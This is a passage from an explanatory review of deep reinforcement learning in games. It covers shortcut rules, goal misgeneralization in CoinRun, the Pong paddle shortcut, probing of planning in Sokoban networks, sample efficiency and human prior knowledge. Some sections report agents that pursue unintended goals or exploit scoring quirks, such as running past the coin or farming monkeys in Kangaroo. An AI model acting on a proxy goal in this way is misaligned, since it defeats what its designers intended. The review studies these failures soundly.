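Several of the highest-scoring networks also earn some of the remaining points by walking back and forth between the first room and the one next to it until the key reappears, instead of travelling to distant rooms for other keys. Mhammedi and Cohan allow this because it is a feature of the game and some levels can't be finished without it. It sometimes lets the agent complete levels faster, and it contributed to the high scores of the best runs, which reached an average of 263,111. Readers can't tell from that average alone whether a network learned to find its way through the pyramid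 or to wait beside the door for another key.

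## 2020 to 2026, shortcuts and plans found inside game-playing networks

A network that plays well may have learned a rule its designers didn't intend. In Pong, an agent can keep its paddle level with the ball or level with the opponent's paddle. If the opponent always follows the ball, both rules lead to nearly the same moves and the same score. To tell such rules apart, researchers either alter the game so that the rules lead to different moves or look for the rule in the network's internal numbers.

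### Small changes to Breakout and Amidar

Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Schema Networks*, trained agents on ordinary Breakout and tested them, without further training, on versions where the ball moved as before but the layout was different. In one, the paddle was a few pixels higher, and in another, a wall stood in the middle of the screen. A third had a group of bricks that reappeared elsewhere after each hit, and a fourth had three balls to juggle and no bricks.

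They compared A3C, the actor-critic method that Greydanus and colleagues also used, with a system of their own. A Schema Network learns small rules about objects. Each rule predicts a reward, or some property of an object at the next step, if several conditions hold now:

prediction = (condition 1 and condition 2) or (condition 3 and condition 4) or …

To choose its actions, the program picks a reward that seems reachable and works backwards through the rules. The average scores were:

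| Version of Breakout | A3C, picture only | A3C, picture and objects | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Not reported | Not reported | 36.3 |
| Raised paddle | 0.6 | 11.1 | 41.4 |
| Middle wall | 9.6 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| Moving target | 6.8 | 6.9 | 21.4 |
| Juggling | −39.4 | −17.5 | −0.1 |

We cannot tell how far A3C's performance fell without its score on the standard game. It had also trained for only 200,000 frames, a thousandth of the usual Atari run, so it may never have played well. Another test is less open to this objection, because both systems trained until they stopped improving. Hitting bricks of six colours earned a point, hitting bricks of two colours lost a point, and the bricks' positions varied. Kansky and colleagues then put all the good bricks on one side. The Schema Network aimed for that side and averaged 5.8 points. A3C did not favour either side and averaged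 1.6 points with object information and −3.8 without it.

Q-networks trained for much longer also proved fragile. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) rebuilt Amidar, a maze game in which the player earns points by walking along each line segment for the first time. They trained an agent for about 50 million steps. It extended the deep Q-network with Double DQN, prioritized replay and a "dueling" design, which estimates the value of a situation separately from the advantage of each action.

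They then filled in one of the 88 segments before the game began. This brought the agent slightly closer to finishing the level, but its reward fell to about a tenth of what it had been. When they filled in up to four segments or moved the player's starting position, the agent mostly stood still and often died without completing a single segment.

The altered games were not much harder in themselves. Agents trained on them from the start earned 77% of the original agent's reward with filled segments and 90% with random starting positions. The comparison is less useful for games with fewer enemies, where an agent trained this way earned only 14%.

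Witty and colleagues also compared the network's forecasts with what the agent went on to earn:

error = predicted return − actual return

In the ordinary game, the forecast errors were small and about as often negative as positive. The forecasts were consistently too high in altered games and in ordinary games that the agent took over from a person or another agent. The reward fell most in situations where the outputs of the last hidden layer were furthest from any in training, which suggests that the network failed because it did not recognise these situations.

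The training was partly to blame, because every game began in the same position and contained no randomness, so the agent could do well by memorising a route. When Witty and colleagues began each training game with 50 random actions, the agent's reward in the altered games nearly doubled. Halving the fully connected layers also helped, but training until the score levelled off made the agent slightly worse at coping with changes.

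### An agent that runs past the coin

An agent that stands still has lost its skill, but other agents still act capably in a new setting while seeming to pursue something other than the reward they trained on. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) call this second failure goal misgeneralization.

Langosco and colleagues' main example is CoinRun, a game with a very large number of computer-generated levels. The player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. The researchers trained agents with PPO on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, then put the coin in random places. The agents still crossed the levels skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

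Running right often leads into the coin by accident, so the success rate alone can hide the mistake. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels where the coin was placed at random, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. When it missed the coin, it kept going right.

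More varied training largely fixes the problem. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when only 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents that trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find coins anywhere. However, a designer has to know which two things to separate. CoinRun's levels already varied widely, except in the position of the coin.

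Like A3C, PPO trains an actor and a critic, and Langosco and colleagues examined what each had learned. On 950 pictures, the critic's estimates of the return were much higher near the end of the level, but a visible coin made no clear difference. They then made the end wall permeable. The critic gave its highest values just in front of the wall, but the actor went through it in all 114 cases. The critic had apparently learned to value the wall, while the actor had learned to move right. Neither had learned to seek the coin, and the critic's values would have been a misleading explanation of the actor's moves.

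A different game shows how rare rewards can encourage this kind of mistake. The agent collects keys, each of which opens one chest, and only opening a chest brings a reward. The agent was trained with twice as many chests as keys, so finding keys was the hard part, and then tested with twice as many keys as chests. In the test, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Langosco and colleagues suggest that it learned to value keys partly because it reached keys more often than it opened chests.

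They also offer a way to distinguish a wrong goal from lost skill. It compares two probabilities for the path an agent took:

P(path if goal-directed) = Σ P(path | goal) × P(goal)

P(path if not goal-directed) = Σ P(path | fixed policy) × P(fixed policy)

The method compares two probabilities, one for the agent pursuing a goal and one for it following a fixed policy, each summed over all the goals or policies under consideration. On a small grid, one agent walked efficiently to the place where the goal had been during training. The goal probability was about eight million times the fixed-policy probability, so the method classed the agent as pursuing a goal, though the wrong one. For an agent that got stuck when its starting position changed, the fixed-policy probability was higher. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger games, where researchers have to judge from the agent's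 behaviour.

### Following the wrong paddle in Pong

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) used a readable agent, called a SCoBot, to find a wrong rule in Pong, one of the deep Q-network's best games. A SCoBot receives a list of objects and calculates relations between them, such as distances and speeds. A decision tree then chooses the action. To make the tree, the researchers trained a small network to choose actions and copied it into a tree with VIPER. They took the objects from the console's memory, so the agent did not have to recognise them in the picture.

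In one situation, the tree based its move on the vertical distance between the two paddles and made little use of the ball. Delfosse and colleagues then found that the opponent's paddle follows the ball's height with a short delay. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the correlation between the two heights was 99.6%. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the opponent's paddle the more reliable guide.

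The researchers tested whether ordinary networks used the same shortcut by making the opponent invisible while it kept playing. PPO agents with the convolutional design of the 2015 network fell to the level of random play, and deep Q-networks fell similarly. Saliency maps had not revealed the shortcut, because they marked the ball and both paddles.

Hiding a paddle also produces a picture unlike any in the network's training, so this test alone can't prove that the network used the paddle to find the ball. In a second version, the opponent stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball. Each picture still looks ordinary, but the paddle's position no longer indicates where the ball is going, and the agents failed here too. Delfosse and colleagues also deleted the opponent from a SCoBot's list of objects and retrained it. The new agent played both ordinary Pong and the version with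 the invisible opponent, which shows that an agent can play well without the shortcut.

A more frequent reward also led to a better rule in Pong. A beginner has to hit the ball with the edge of the paddle to beat the opponent, and random play earned a point only about once every 2,230 steps. Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball, which reduced the wait to about 820 steps. Agents trained with this reward did not depend on the opponent's position. But the reward also indicated which object mattered, so the experiment doesn't show that frequency alone would have helped.

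The agents' behaviour in Kangaroo comes instead from how the game awards points. The player is supposed to climb to a captured baby kangaroo, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. An agent that stays there has learned correctly what its reward favours, as has one that exploits the scoring bug in Montezuma's Revenge. When Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for moving towards the baby, their agent completed the level.

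### Easier versions of Atari games

If an altered game is harder than the original, a lower score is weak evidence of what the agent had learned. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) therefore concentrated on changes that should make a game easier or equally hard. Their collection, HackAtari, makes these changes by overwriting parts of the console's memory while the game runs.

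They tested several kinds of agent on 17 games, most of them after the usual 200 million frames of training. The following scores are averages over the middle half of the test games, for the deep Q-network and for IMPALA, an actor-critic method that used a larger network:

| Game and change | DQN, original | DQN, altered | IMPALA, original | IMPALA, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stops after its shot | 19 | −15 | 9 | 6 |
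| Freeway, all cars stopped | 27 | 0 | 33 | 35 |
| Breakout, red paddle and ball | 123 | 4 | 303 | 76 |
| Breakout, all bricks red | 123 | 144 | 303 | 247 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved 3 pixels | 4,173 | 475 | 11,514 | 8,252 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 | 19 | 6,244 | 0 |

To compare games with different scales, Blüml and colleagues subtract the score of random play and calculate the relative change:

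change = [ (altered − random in altered) − (original − random in original) ] / |original − random in original|

If random play scores about −20.7 in both versions of Pong, the deep Q-network's margin over random falls from 39.7 points to 5.7, a change of −86%. A change of −100% would mean the agent played no better than random.

About 130 people took part in a comparison on 15 games. Each practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original for 15 minutes and an altered version for another 15. People scored higher on the altered version in 13 games, slightly lower in Bank Heist and lower by a wider margin in Ms. Pac-Man. Even IMPALA lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games. Extra practice could explain some of the people's improvement, but it is hard to attribute the networks' losses to the altered games being more difficult when beginners did better on them.

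The size of a drop in score doesn't measure how wrong a rule is, because some changes also remove ways to earn points. Removing the monkeys from Kangaroo removes the points for punching them, and Seaquest without enemies has none to shoot. Some scores even rose, and the deep Q-network's score in Star Gunner roughly quadrupled when the flying enemies stopped moving. In Freeway, the deep Q-network scored zero with all the cars stopped, although IMPALA's 35 points show that crossing was easy. The deep Q-network may have used the moving cars as a cue, or it may just never have met such a screen. The evidence for a wrong rule is stronger in Pong, where the researchers identified the cue, removed it and trained an agent that didn't need it.

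Agents that received lists of objects coped well with changes of colour. SCoBots lost less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games, but they and the other object-based agents still did badly after many changes to how a game worked. Readable inputs made it easier for people to spot the wrong rule an agent had learned in Pong, but did not prevent the agent from learning it.

### Finding and removing features in a CoinRun network

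Altering a game can show that an agent depends on something, but not how the network represents it. In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Jacob Hilton and colleagues examined a convolutional network they had trained with PPO to play CoinRun. They took the outputs of one hidden layer on many screens and used a form of matrix factorization to find a few patterns that together accounted for most of the activity. Several patterns matched recognisable objects, such as coins, enemies and rotating saw blades. They calculated how much each pattern raised or lowered the critic's estimate on a given screen.

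To test these labels, Hilton and colleagues edited the network's weights to stop it responding to one pattern at a time. An agent that could not respond to the pattern for saw blades died on saw blades much more often, while its other abilities suffered less. This is stronger evidence than a saliency map, because the label can be used to predict which mistake the edited agent will make. They also found that features were harder to interpret in networks trained on few levels, and proposed that a network develops recognisable features only if its training is varied enough.

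Their agent could evidently recognise a coin, while the critic that Langosco and colleagues tested gave the coin almost no weight. These results from different networks are compatible, because a network can contain a feature for an object without using that object as a goal.

### A plan inside a Sokoban network

Coins and saw blades are visible on the screen, but a network must construct any plan it has. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans in an agent that plays Sokoban. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small warehouse and can't pull them, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

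The agent was a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), which Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Unlike the deep Q-network, it has a memory that lasts from step to step, and it was trained with IMPALA, following the 2019 set-up. The memory has three layers, each a grid with one cell per square of the board and 32 numbers per cell. The network updates this memory in three "ticks" before each move. It is "model-free", which means that nobody gave it a simulator of the game or a search program, and it learned by trial and error over 250 million steps.

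Bush and colleagues guessed that a plan would include, for each square, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Each can be up, down, left, right or never.

They searched for these facts with linear probes, which are simple formulas that try to read an answer from a network's internal numbers. If g is the list of 32 numbers for a square, the probe gives each answer k a score:

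score of k = w(k) · g

The dot means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results. The probe predicts the answer with the highest score. Suppose g had only two numbers, (1.0, 0.5), and the weights were (2, −1) for "up" and (0.5, 1) for "never". The scores would be 1.5 and 1.0, so the probe would predict "up".

The researchers trained the probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 others. A probe has just 160 weights, so it can do little of the puzzle-solving itself. Probes trained on the raw board did much worse than those that read the network's memory. Adding the numbers from neighbouring squares hardly improved the memory probes, so most of the information about a square's future was in that square's own cell.

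When the predictions were drawn on the board as arrows, they mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some games the network first formed a direct route, then replaced it with a longer one when the direct route turned out to be blocked.

### Changing the plan and giving it more time

A probe can find information that a network contains but never uses. Bush and colleagues therefore changed the supposed plan and watched what the agent did. To make the network represent answer k for a square, they added the probe's weights to its memory:

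new g = g + w(k)

In the example with two numbers, adding the weights for "never" changes g to (1.5, 1.5). The score for "up" stays at 1.5, while the score for "never" rises to 2.25, so the prediction changes.

They built levels with a short and a long solution. On the short route they added "never", and at the start of the long one they added the direction that leads into it. A trial succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route, which it would not normally choose. For comparison, they repeated the trials with random weights of similar size:

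| Layer | Player's route, probe weights | Player's route, random weights | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random weights sometimes worked, perhaps because any disturbance along the short route can deter the agent from taking it, but their results varied widely. The probe weights did much better for the player's route in every layer and for the box's route in the third layer. The agent's moves therefore depend on these numbers as one would expect if the numbers represented a plan.

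The agent's plan improves when it has extra time. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps of a game, which gave it 15 more ticks, and the probes predicted its later moves with steadily increasing accuracy. They also tested versions of the network saved during the first 50 million steps of training. The versions whose plans the probes could read well were the ones that solved more levels when given time to wait. Guez and colleagues had found that the share of levels solved rose by 4.7% when the network received the first screen ten times.

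A deep Q-network can't benefit from waiting in this way, because the network repeats the same calculation and gets the same Q-values if the screen doesn't change.

### From the plan to the weights

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined another DRC agent, which played from pictures, and found that they could read much of its plan without probes. Each cell holds 32 numbers, one for each channel, so the three layers have 96 channels. The researchers inspected them all and found that in 59, a high number on a square meant that the player or a box would later move from there in a certain direction. Some of these channels tracked roughly the next ten steps and others tracked later moves, so the network could plan to push two boxes across the same square in different directions at different times. The researchers found no pattern in 21 channels.

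To test their labels, they stopped some of the channels from carrying information over from earlier steps. Doing this to the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels the agent solved by 57.6%, while doing it to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Because the groups differ in size, they also tried 37 randomly selected path channels, and the share still fell by 41.3%. Changing the channels for box movements made the agent take a different action of their choosing 86.3% of the time, slightly more often than using the best probes for boxes (82.5%).

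Taufeeque and colleagues then traced how the network's weights build the plan. Suppose a box is in column 2 of an empty row and its target is in column 7. In simplified form, the process is:

1. Weights that respond to the picture raise the "push right" channel at the box, in column 2, and just before the target, in column 6.
2. Other weights copy a high number to the next square along the route, forwards from column 2 to 3 and backwards from column 6 to 5.
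3. The two ends meet in column 4, and the channel now contains the complete route.
4. If a wall is in the way, it produces negative numbers. The copying weights carry these back along the route and erase it, so another route can take its place.

The weights that extend a route straight ahead are larger than those that turn it, so the network's routes tend to turn only when necessary. When two routes conflict, the stronger one suppresses the other.

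This account led to a successful prediction. The agent had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, and on a much larger board its long routes faded before they were complete. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the copying weights by 1.4, the agent solved a 40-by-40 level. They found similar weights in four other networks they had trained separately, so the plan was not an accident of one training run.

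The DRC's design made this work easier because each part of its memory corresponds to a square on the board, so researchers knew where to look. By contrast, most of a deep Q-network's weights lead into units that combine information from the whole screen. Researchers also had an idea of what to look for, because Sokoban solutions consist of moves from square to square. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a network of a different design and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

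### Looking for features without choosing them first

A linear probe can only find a concept that somebody has thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders, which became popular in research on language models, look for features without a list of concepts chosen in advance. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) explains why they might help with a network that controls a robot. The network represents far more concepts than a layer has numbers, so each number mixes parts of many concepts, and each concept is spread over several numbers. The autoencoder rewrites the layer's output as a longer list in which nearly every entry is zero and, ideally, each entry stands for one concept.

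*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies this method to agents for the Game of Hidden Rules, in which a player sorts pieces without knowing which moves the rule allows. If h is the network's internal list and z the new, longer one, training minimizes:

loss = ‖D(z) − h‖² + β × (sum of the entries of z) + α × ‖G(z) − ℓ‖²

The first part measures how well a decoder D can rebuild h from z. The second keeps most entries of z at zero. The third, with α = 0.1, measures how well another formula, G, can use z to predict the scores ℓ that the agent gives its possible actions. It pushes the autoencoder to keep information that affects what the agent does.

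Favouring few entries does not guarantee a correct explanation. Suppose an autoencoder has learned three directions in a layer with two numbers: (1, 0) for a key, (0, 1) for a skull and (0.7, 0.7) for a ladder. The list h = (0.7, 0.7) could mean 0.7 of a key plus 0.7 of a skull, or one ladder. Both rebuild h exactly, but the entries add up to 1.4 in the first case and 1 in the second, so the loss is lower for the ladder even if the screen shows a key and a skull. Researchers still have to test a feature by changing it, as they did in CoinRun and Sokoban.

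Another approach is to make the network simpler during training. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) does this with a small Pong network whose six inputs are the heights of the two paddles and the position and speed of the ball. Training penalises connections, so few remain, and researchers can follow those from input to action. Tracing these connections showed that simplifying the network had not prevented the fault Delfosse and colleagues had found, a reliance on the opponent's paddle.

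## 2016 to 2026, how much play is needed and what prior knowledge saves

Critics of the deep Q-network also complained that it needed 38 days of play for every game. Most people can play a new Atari game passably after a few minutes. But they already know about objects, ladders and keys, so it isn't clear how much of their speed comes from this knowledge rather than from a better way of learning.

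### Why learning from pixels takes so long

A deep Q-network starts with random weights and no representation of objects. Before it can learn what a skull does, it has to learn filters that respond to skulls, and its only training signal for this is the error in its predicted return.

This feedback contains very little information. Suppose a game gives a reward of 1 on one step in 1,000, at random. Information theory measures what an observer learns from an event in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. For this game, the average is:

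0.001 × log₂(1/0.001) + 0.999 × log₂(1/0.999) ≈ 0.011 bits per step

At 15 steps a second, the reward provides about ten bits of information a minute. A full training run of 50 million steps provides about 570,000 bits, or a third of a bit for each of the network's 1.7 million weights. The screens contain far more information, but the network is trained only to predict returns from them.

The network also has to relearn values as it improves. Suppose it values the top of a ladder at only 0.1 because it cannot yet time the jump to the key. It then trains its estimates for screens further down the ladder towards targets just below 0.1. Once it learns the jump and the value at the top rises to 0.9, those targets are out of date, and it has to train on the same screens again. A better policy also leads to new screens, where the old estimates may be badly wrong.

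### How fast people learn

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) compared people with deep Q-networks on the Atari game Frostbite. The player jumps between moving ice floes to build an igloo, avoids bears and birds, and has to get inside before time runs out. The 2015 network had about 500 times as much practice as the professional tester but scored less than 10% as much. A later version with prioritized replay reached 83% of the tester's score, but it was below 3.5% after two hours of play, which was how long the tester had practiced. Random play scores about 1.5%.

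Two of the researchers then tried the game after watching two minutes of expert play. One scored 3,520 points after about five minutes of practice and 7,810 after 15. The other went from 4,060 to 6,710 in no more than 20 minutes. The tester had averaged 4,335. These are single games by two people, so they indicate only roughly how fast people learn.

In a larger test, reported in *Human Learning in Atari*, Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues (2017) recruited 127 people online, gave each of them one unfamiliar game out of four, and told them only which keys they could use. Players beat random play within the first minute. In three of the four games, some reached the tester's level within 15 minutes, and in all four they needed only a few minutes to pass the score of a Double DQN agent that had played for 115 hours. The comparison slightly favors people because the researchers plotted each player's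 best score so far.

Tsividis and colleagues noted that the comparison is also unfair because people start with a working visual system, while the network has to build one. They therefore also compared how fast people and the network improved from the same score, including scores at which the network already played fairly well.

People can also switch goals. Lake and colleagues list others for Frostbite, such as getting the lowest possible score, dying as fast as possible, or beating a friend by only a few points. A person could attempt any of these immediately, but a deep Q-network would have to train again. Its Q-values forecast one particular reward, and it has no separate description of the game from which to work out new Q-values.

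### Hiding what people already know

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much prior knowledge helps people play. They built a game that resembles Montezuma's Revenge, with platforms, ladders, spikes, an enemy, a key and a door. The only reward came from reaching the door with the key. They then redrew the game to hide one kind of cue at a time, without changing its rules or shortest route. A different group of 120 people played each version, without any instructions about the goal.

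| Version | Minutes to finish | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects and ladders drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space filled with textures like those of the platforms | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Dangers drawn as treats, key and door drawn as dangers | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Textured space, and no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Plain blocks, with decoy blocks everywhere else | 7.7 | 20.2 |
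| Objects, meanings, footholds and similarity all hidden | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did. Players who knew what keys are for could therefore work out the order of the subtasks before they received any reward. The decoys hurt performance even more than the plain blocks, which suggests that people usually explore by walking up to whatever stands out. Changing how things worked had a smaller effect. Players took 3.6 minutes when ladders needed a zigzag of key presses, and about three minutes when the researchers turned the game on its side or reversed the controls.

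The 20-minute figure is probably too low for people in general, because many players gave up and the researchers had to raise the pay. Some who finished said they could do so only by memorising the route.

A redrawn game might be harder to see, so Dubey and colleagues also trained a network on smaller versions. They used an agent with a curiosity bonus because A3C had not come close to solving even the small game after 10 million steps. Hiding meanings, objects or footholds made no significant difference to the agent. It needed nearly twice as many steps when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because convolutions have a built-in bias toward visual similarity.

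In the small game, hiding these cues reduced people's advantage over the network from a factor of about 1,300 to about 600. People finished the original game with about 3,000 key presses and the version the researchers had redrawn with about 6,500, while the network needed about 4 million for each. Even without the cues, people still had their eyesight, their memory, and some idea of how games work.

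Tsividis and colleagues had found no such effect in Frostbite. When they blurred the birds, fish, crabs and clams, players scored 417 points in their first game, compared with 356 in the normal version, a difference that chance could easily explain. But they left the water, ice floes and igloo recognisable. Unlike a key and a door, a bird also gives players little idea of what to do, because in a video game it may be either food or a threat. Players did do better if they first read the manual, averaging 1,848 points in their first game, or watched someone else play, averaging 1,144.

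Prior knowledge can also mislead players. Dubey and colleagues tested 30 people on a small game with a princess and several invisible rewards. They went straight to the princess, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

### A program that starts with objects

If people learn quickly because they look for objects and rules, a program built to do the same should learn quickly too. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues built such a program, EMPA, and compared it with 300 people on 90 games (*Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, 2021). The games are simpler than Atari games, but in several of them rewards are very rare.

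EMPA tries to find the rules of the game. It considers possible descriptions, each of which states how every kind of object moves and what happens when two kinds touch, and it rates them by Bayes' rule:

p(rules | what happened) ∝ p(what happened | rules) × p(rules)

A game with ten kinds of object has more than 10³⁷ possible descriptions. To narrow them down, the agent plans a route to an object it has never touched, even if the route takes many steps and earns no points. It then uses the most probable description as a simulator to search for a way to win.

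The researchers scored efficiency as the share of levels won multiplied by the levels won per step. In a game about pushing boxes to reach a key, EMPA won all five levels in under 1,000 steps, for a score of at least 1 × 5/1,000 = 0.005. Double DQN won only two levels, which took 250,000 steps, so its score was 0.4 × 2/250,000, about 1,600 times lower. EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 of the 90 games, while Double DQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67. When the researchers replaced EMPA's exploration method with epsilon-greedy, it failed completely in many games that require a sequence of subtasks before a win.

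EMPA, however, started with a large advantage. It received a list of objects, positions and contacts instead of pixels, and it expressed its rules in a subset of the language in which the games are written, so the true rules were among the candidates from the beginning. As with the expert-written symbols for Montezuma's Revenge, people had already decided much of what matters. EMPA's success supports the view that knowledge about objects reduces the practice needed, but it doesn't show how a network could acquire that knowledge from a screen.

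### Two hours of play

Other researchers kept pixels as the input and tried to make agents learn more from each step. They usually test agents on Atari 100k, which allows 100,000 steps on each of 26 games. That is 400,000 frames per game, or just under two hours of play. This is 0.2% of the play the 2015 network had, and roughly matches the human tester's practice time.

The test comes from SimPLe, which Łukasz Kaiser and colleagues published in 2019. SimPLe trains one network to predict the next screen and reward, and a policy then practises inside those predictions. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) points out that the agent needs the real game only to build this learned simulator, or world model, and the long trial and error requires no further play. Predicting screens also gives the network thousands of numbers to learn from at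 each step instead of one. SimPLe averaged 44% of the human level, with a median of 14%.

EfficientZero, by Weirui Ye and colleagues, averaged 194% in 2021, with a median of 109%. It adapts DeepMind's MuZero, which looks several moves ahead in a learned model before it acts. The model predicts rewards, values and a compressed summary of the next screen rather than its pixels. The most useful addition was training each predicted summary to match the one computed from the real next screen, which gave the model plenty of feedback even without a reward.

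Bigger, Better, Faster (BBF), which Max Schwarzer and colleagues published in 2023, reached about the human level without searching ahead. It is a descendant of the deep Q-network and differs from it mainly in how hard it trains:

- It makes eight updates for every step, while the 2015 network made one for every four steps. With 32 records in each update, it uses a record about 256 times instead of eight.
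- Its network is much larger, and also learns to predict its own later summaries of the screen.
- It regularly resets part of its weights and retrains on the stored records, because a network that trains this intensively on a few early screens becomes worse at learning from later ones.
- It begins with returns over ten steps and a low discount factor, which carry rewards back quickly, and moves to shorter returns and a higher discount factor as its estimates improve.

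Such heavy reuse is now normal. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) notes that such a small budget forces agents to train on the same records repeatedly.

Later results are harder to rank, partly because researchers average the 26 games differently. If an agent scores 0%, 5%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 100%, 300% and 800% of the human level on eight games, its mean is 166% and its median is 50%. The interquartile mean, which leaves out the top and bottom quarters of the scores, is 55%. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) prefers the interquartile mean because a few easy games, such as Breakout and Boxing, can inflate the ordinary mean.

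By that measure, the best agent in the same paper, MeanQ-BBF, scored 0.96 of the human level in November 2026, compared with 0.84 for a new run of BBF. But Schwarzer and colleagues originally reported about 1.05 for BBF, so whether MeanQ-BBF improves on BBF depends on which run is used for comparison. MeanQ-BBF averages the estimates of several Q-networks, which reduces the overestimation that Double DQN also addresses. If five networks made independent errors, averaging them would roughly halve the overestimate of 0.89 in the earlier example with 18 worthless actions.

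Among world-model agents, *DyMoDreamer* (2025) reports a mean of 157% and a median of 71%, against 125% and 49% for the widely used DreamerV3. In 2026, *Mixture-of-World Models* reached a mean of 110% with a single model for all the games, close to the 114% that the same researchers got when they reran STORM, an earlier design. None of these agents beats EfficientZero's mean from 2021. The large reduction in the amount of play needed came between 2019 and 2023, and more recent work has not clearly extended it.

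Atari 100k doesn't include Montezuma's Revenge. Kaiser and colleagues kept only the games on which SimPLe or Rainbow beat random play within the budget, so the test leaves out games where neither did. The reference scores in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) do include Freeway, where rare rewards are again a problem. *DyMoDreamer* reports average Freeway scores of 0 for both DreamerV3 and STORM, 6.4 for its own agent, which was helped by some epsilon-greedy actions, and 33 for DIAMOND, another world-model agent. A learned simulator's rewards are based on those the agent has seen, so practising inside it cannot reveal a kind of reward the agent has never met.

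Scores also depend heavily on luck. In *NASDAQ* (2026), an improved Rainbow averaged 6 points at Freeway over five runs, with a confidence interval from 0 to 17. Researchers often turn off sticky actions in this test, as in *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026), so some scores may reflect memorised action sequences.

### Twenty billion steps of Craftax

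When a simulator is fast enough, practice takes little time, so reducing the amount needed matters less. Craftax is a game of survival and dungeon exploration with 67 achievements, each rewarded the first time the player unlocks it in a game. Matthews and colleagues (*Craftax*, 2024) designed it to run on graphics hardware, and a billion steps of training on a simpler version take less than an hour on a single graphics processor.

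In *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax*, Cornelisse (2026) used PPO to train a network with a short-term memory, starting from random weights. It trained for 20 billion steps, 400 times as many as the 2015 network had on each Atari game. Cornelisse's network earned 71% of the maximum return. It made armour, cast fireballs and reached the sixth of the dungeon's eight levels.

Cornelisse also checked which rewards an untrained network could reach. In 1,000 games of up to 10,000 steps, it unlocked 14 of the 67 achievements at least once. It often made a wooden pickaxe, but it placed a stone in only about 1% of games and entered the dungeon in 0.4%. The easy achievements lead to harder ones, since a player who has learned to make a pickaxe can mine stone and use it for better tools. Craftax therefore has plenty of early rewards, unlike the first room of Montezuma's Revenge. It is hard because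 games can last 100,000 steps, and it takes a great deal of practice to learn which early decisions made a later success possible.

According to the Craftax website, one of the game's designers needed about five hours of play to unlock everything in a single run, or 90,000 steps at an assumed five actions a second. The designer already knew the rules thoroughly, so the comparison measures the value of knowing the game, not how fast a person would learn it.

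### Language models at the joystick

A language model's prior knowledge comes from its training text, which includes writing about keys and doors, and perhaps about the game itself. Researchers have used language models both to guide Q-networks and to play games directly.

In *LLM-Explorer* (2025), a language model suggests which actions a deep Q-network should try when it explores. The average score over 15 Atari games rose from 14.3% of the human level to 19.6%. About two-thirds of that increase came from Freeway, where advice to keep going up helps a lot and the score rose from 5 to 21. In Breakout, which mostly requires timing, the score went from 2.67 to 2.74.

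Sasso, Conserva and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration with Foundation Models*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o play seven games with rare rewards by itself. For each move, the model received four recent screens and the list of possible actions, and had to name one action. The researchers compared it with Rainbow at different stages of training:

| Game | GPT-4o | Rainbow, 250,000 steps | Rainbow, 25 million steps | People |
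|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 21 | 8 | 32 | 29.6 |
| Gravitar | 500 | 64 | 2,405 | 3,351 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 0 | 544 | 4,753 |
| Private Eye | −1,000 | 503 | 1,573 | 69,571 |
| Venture | 0 | 8 | 1,513 | 1,188 |

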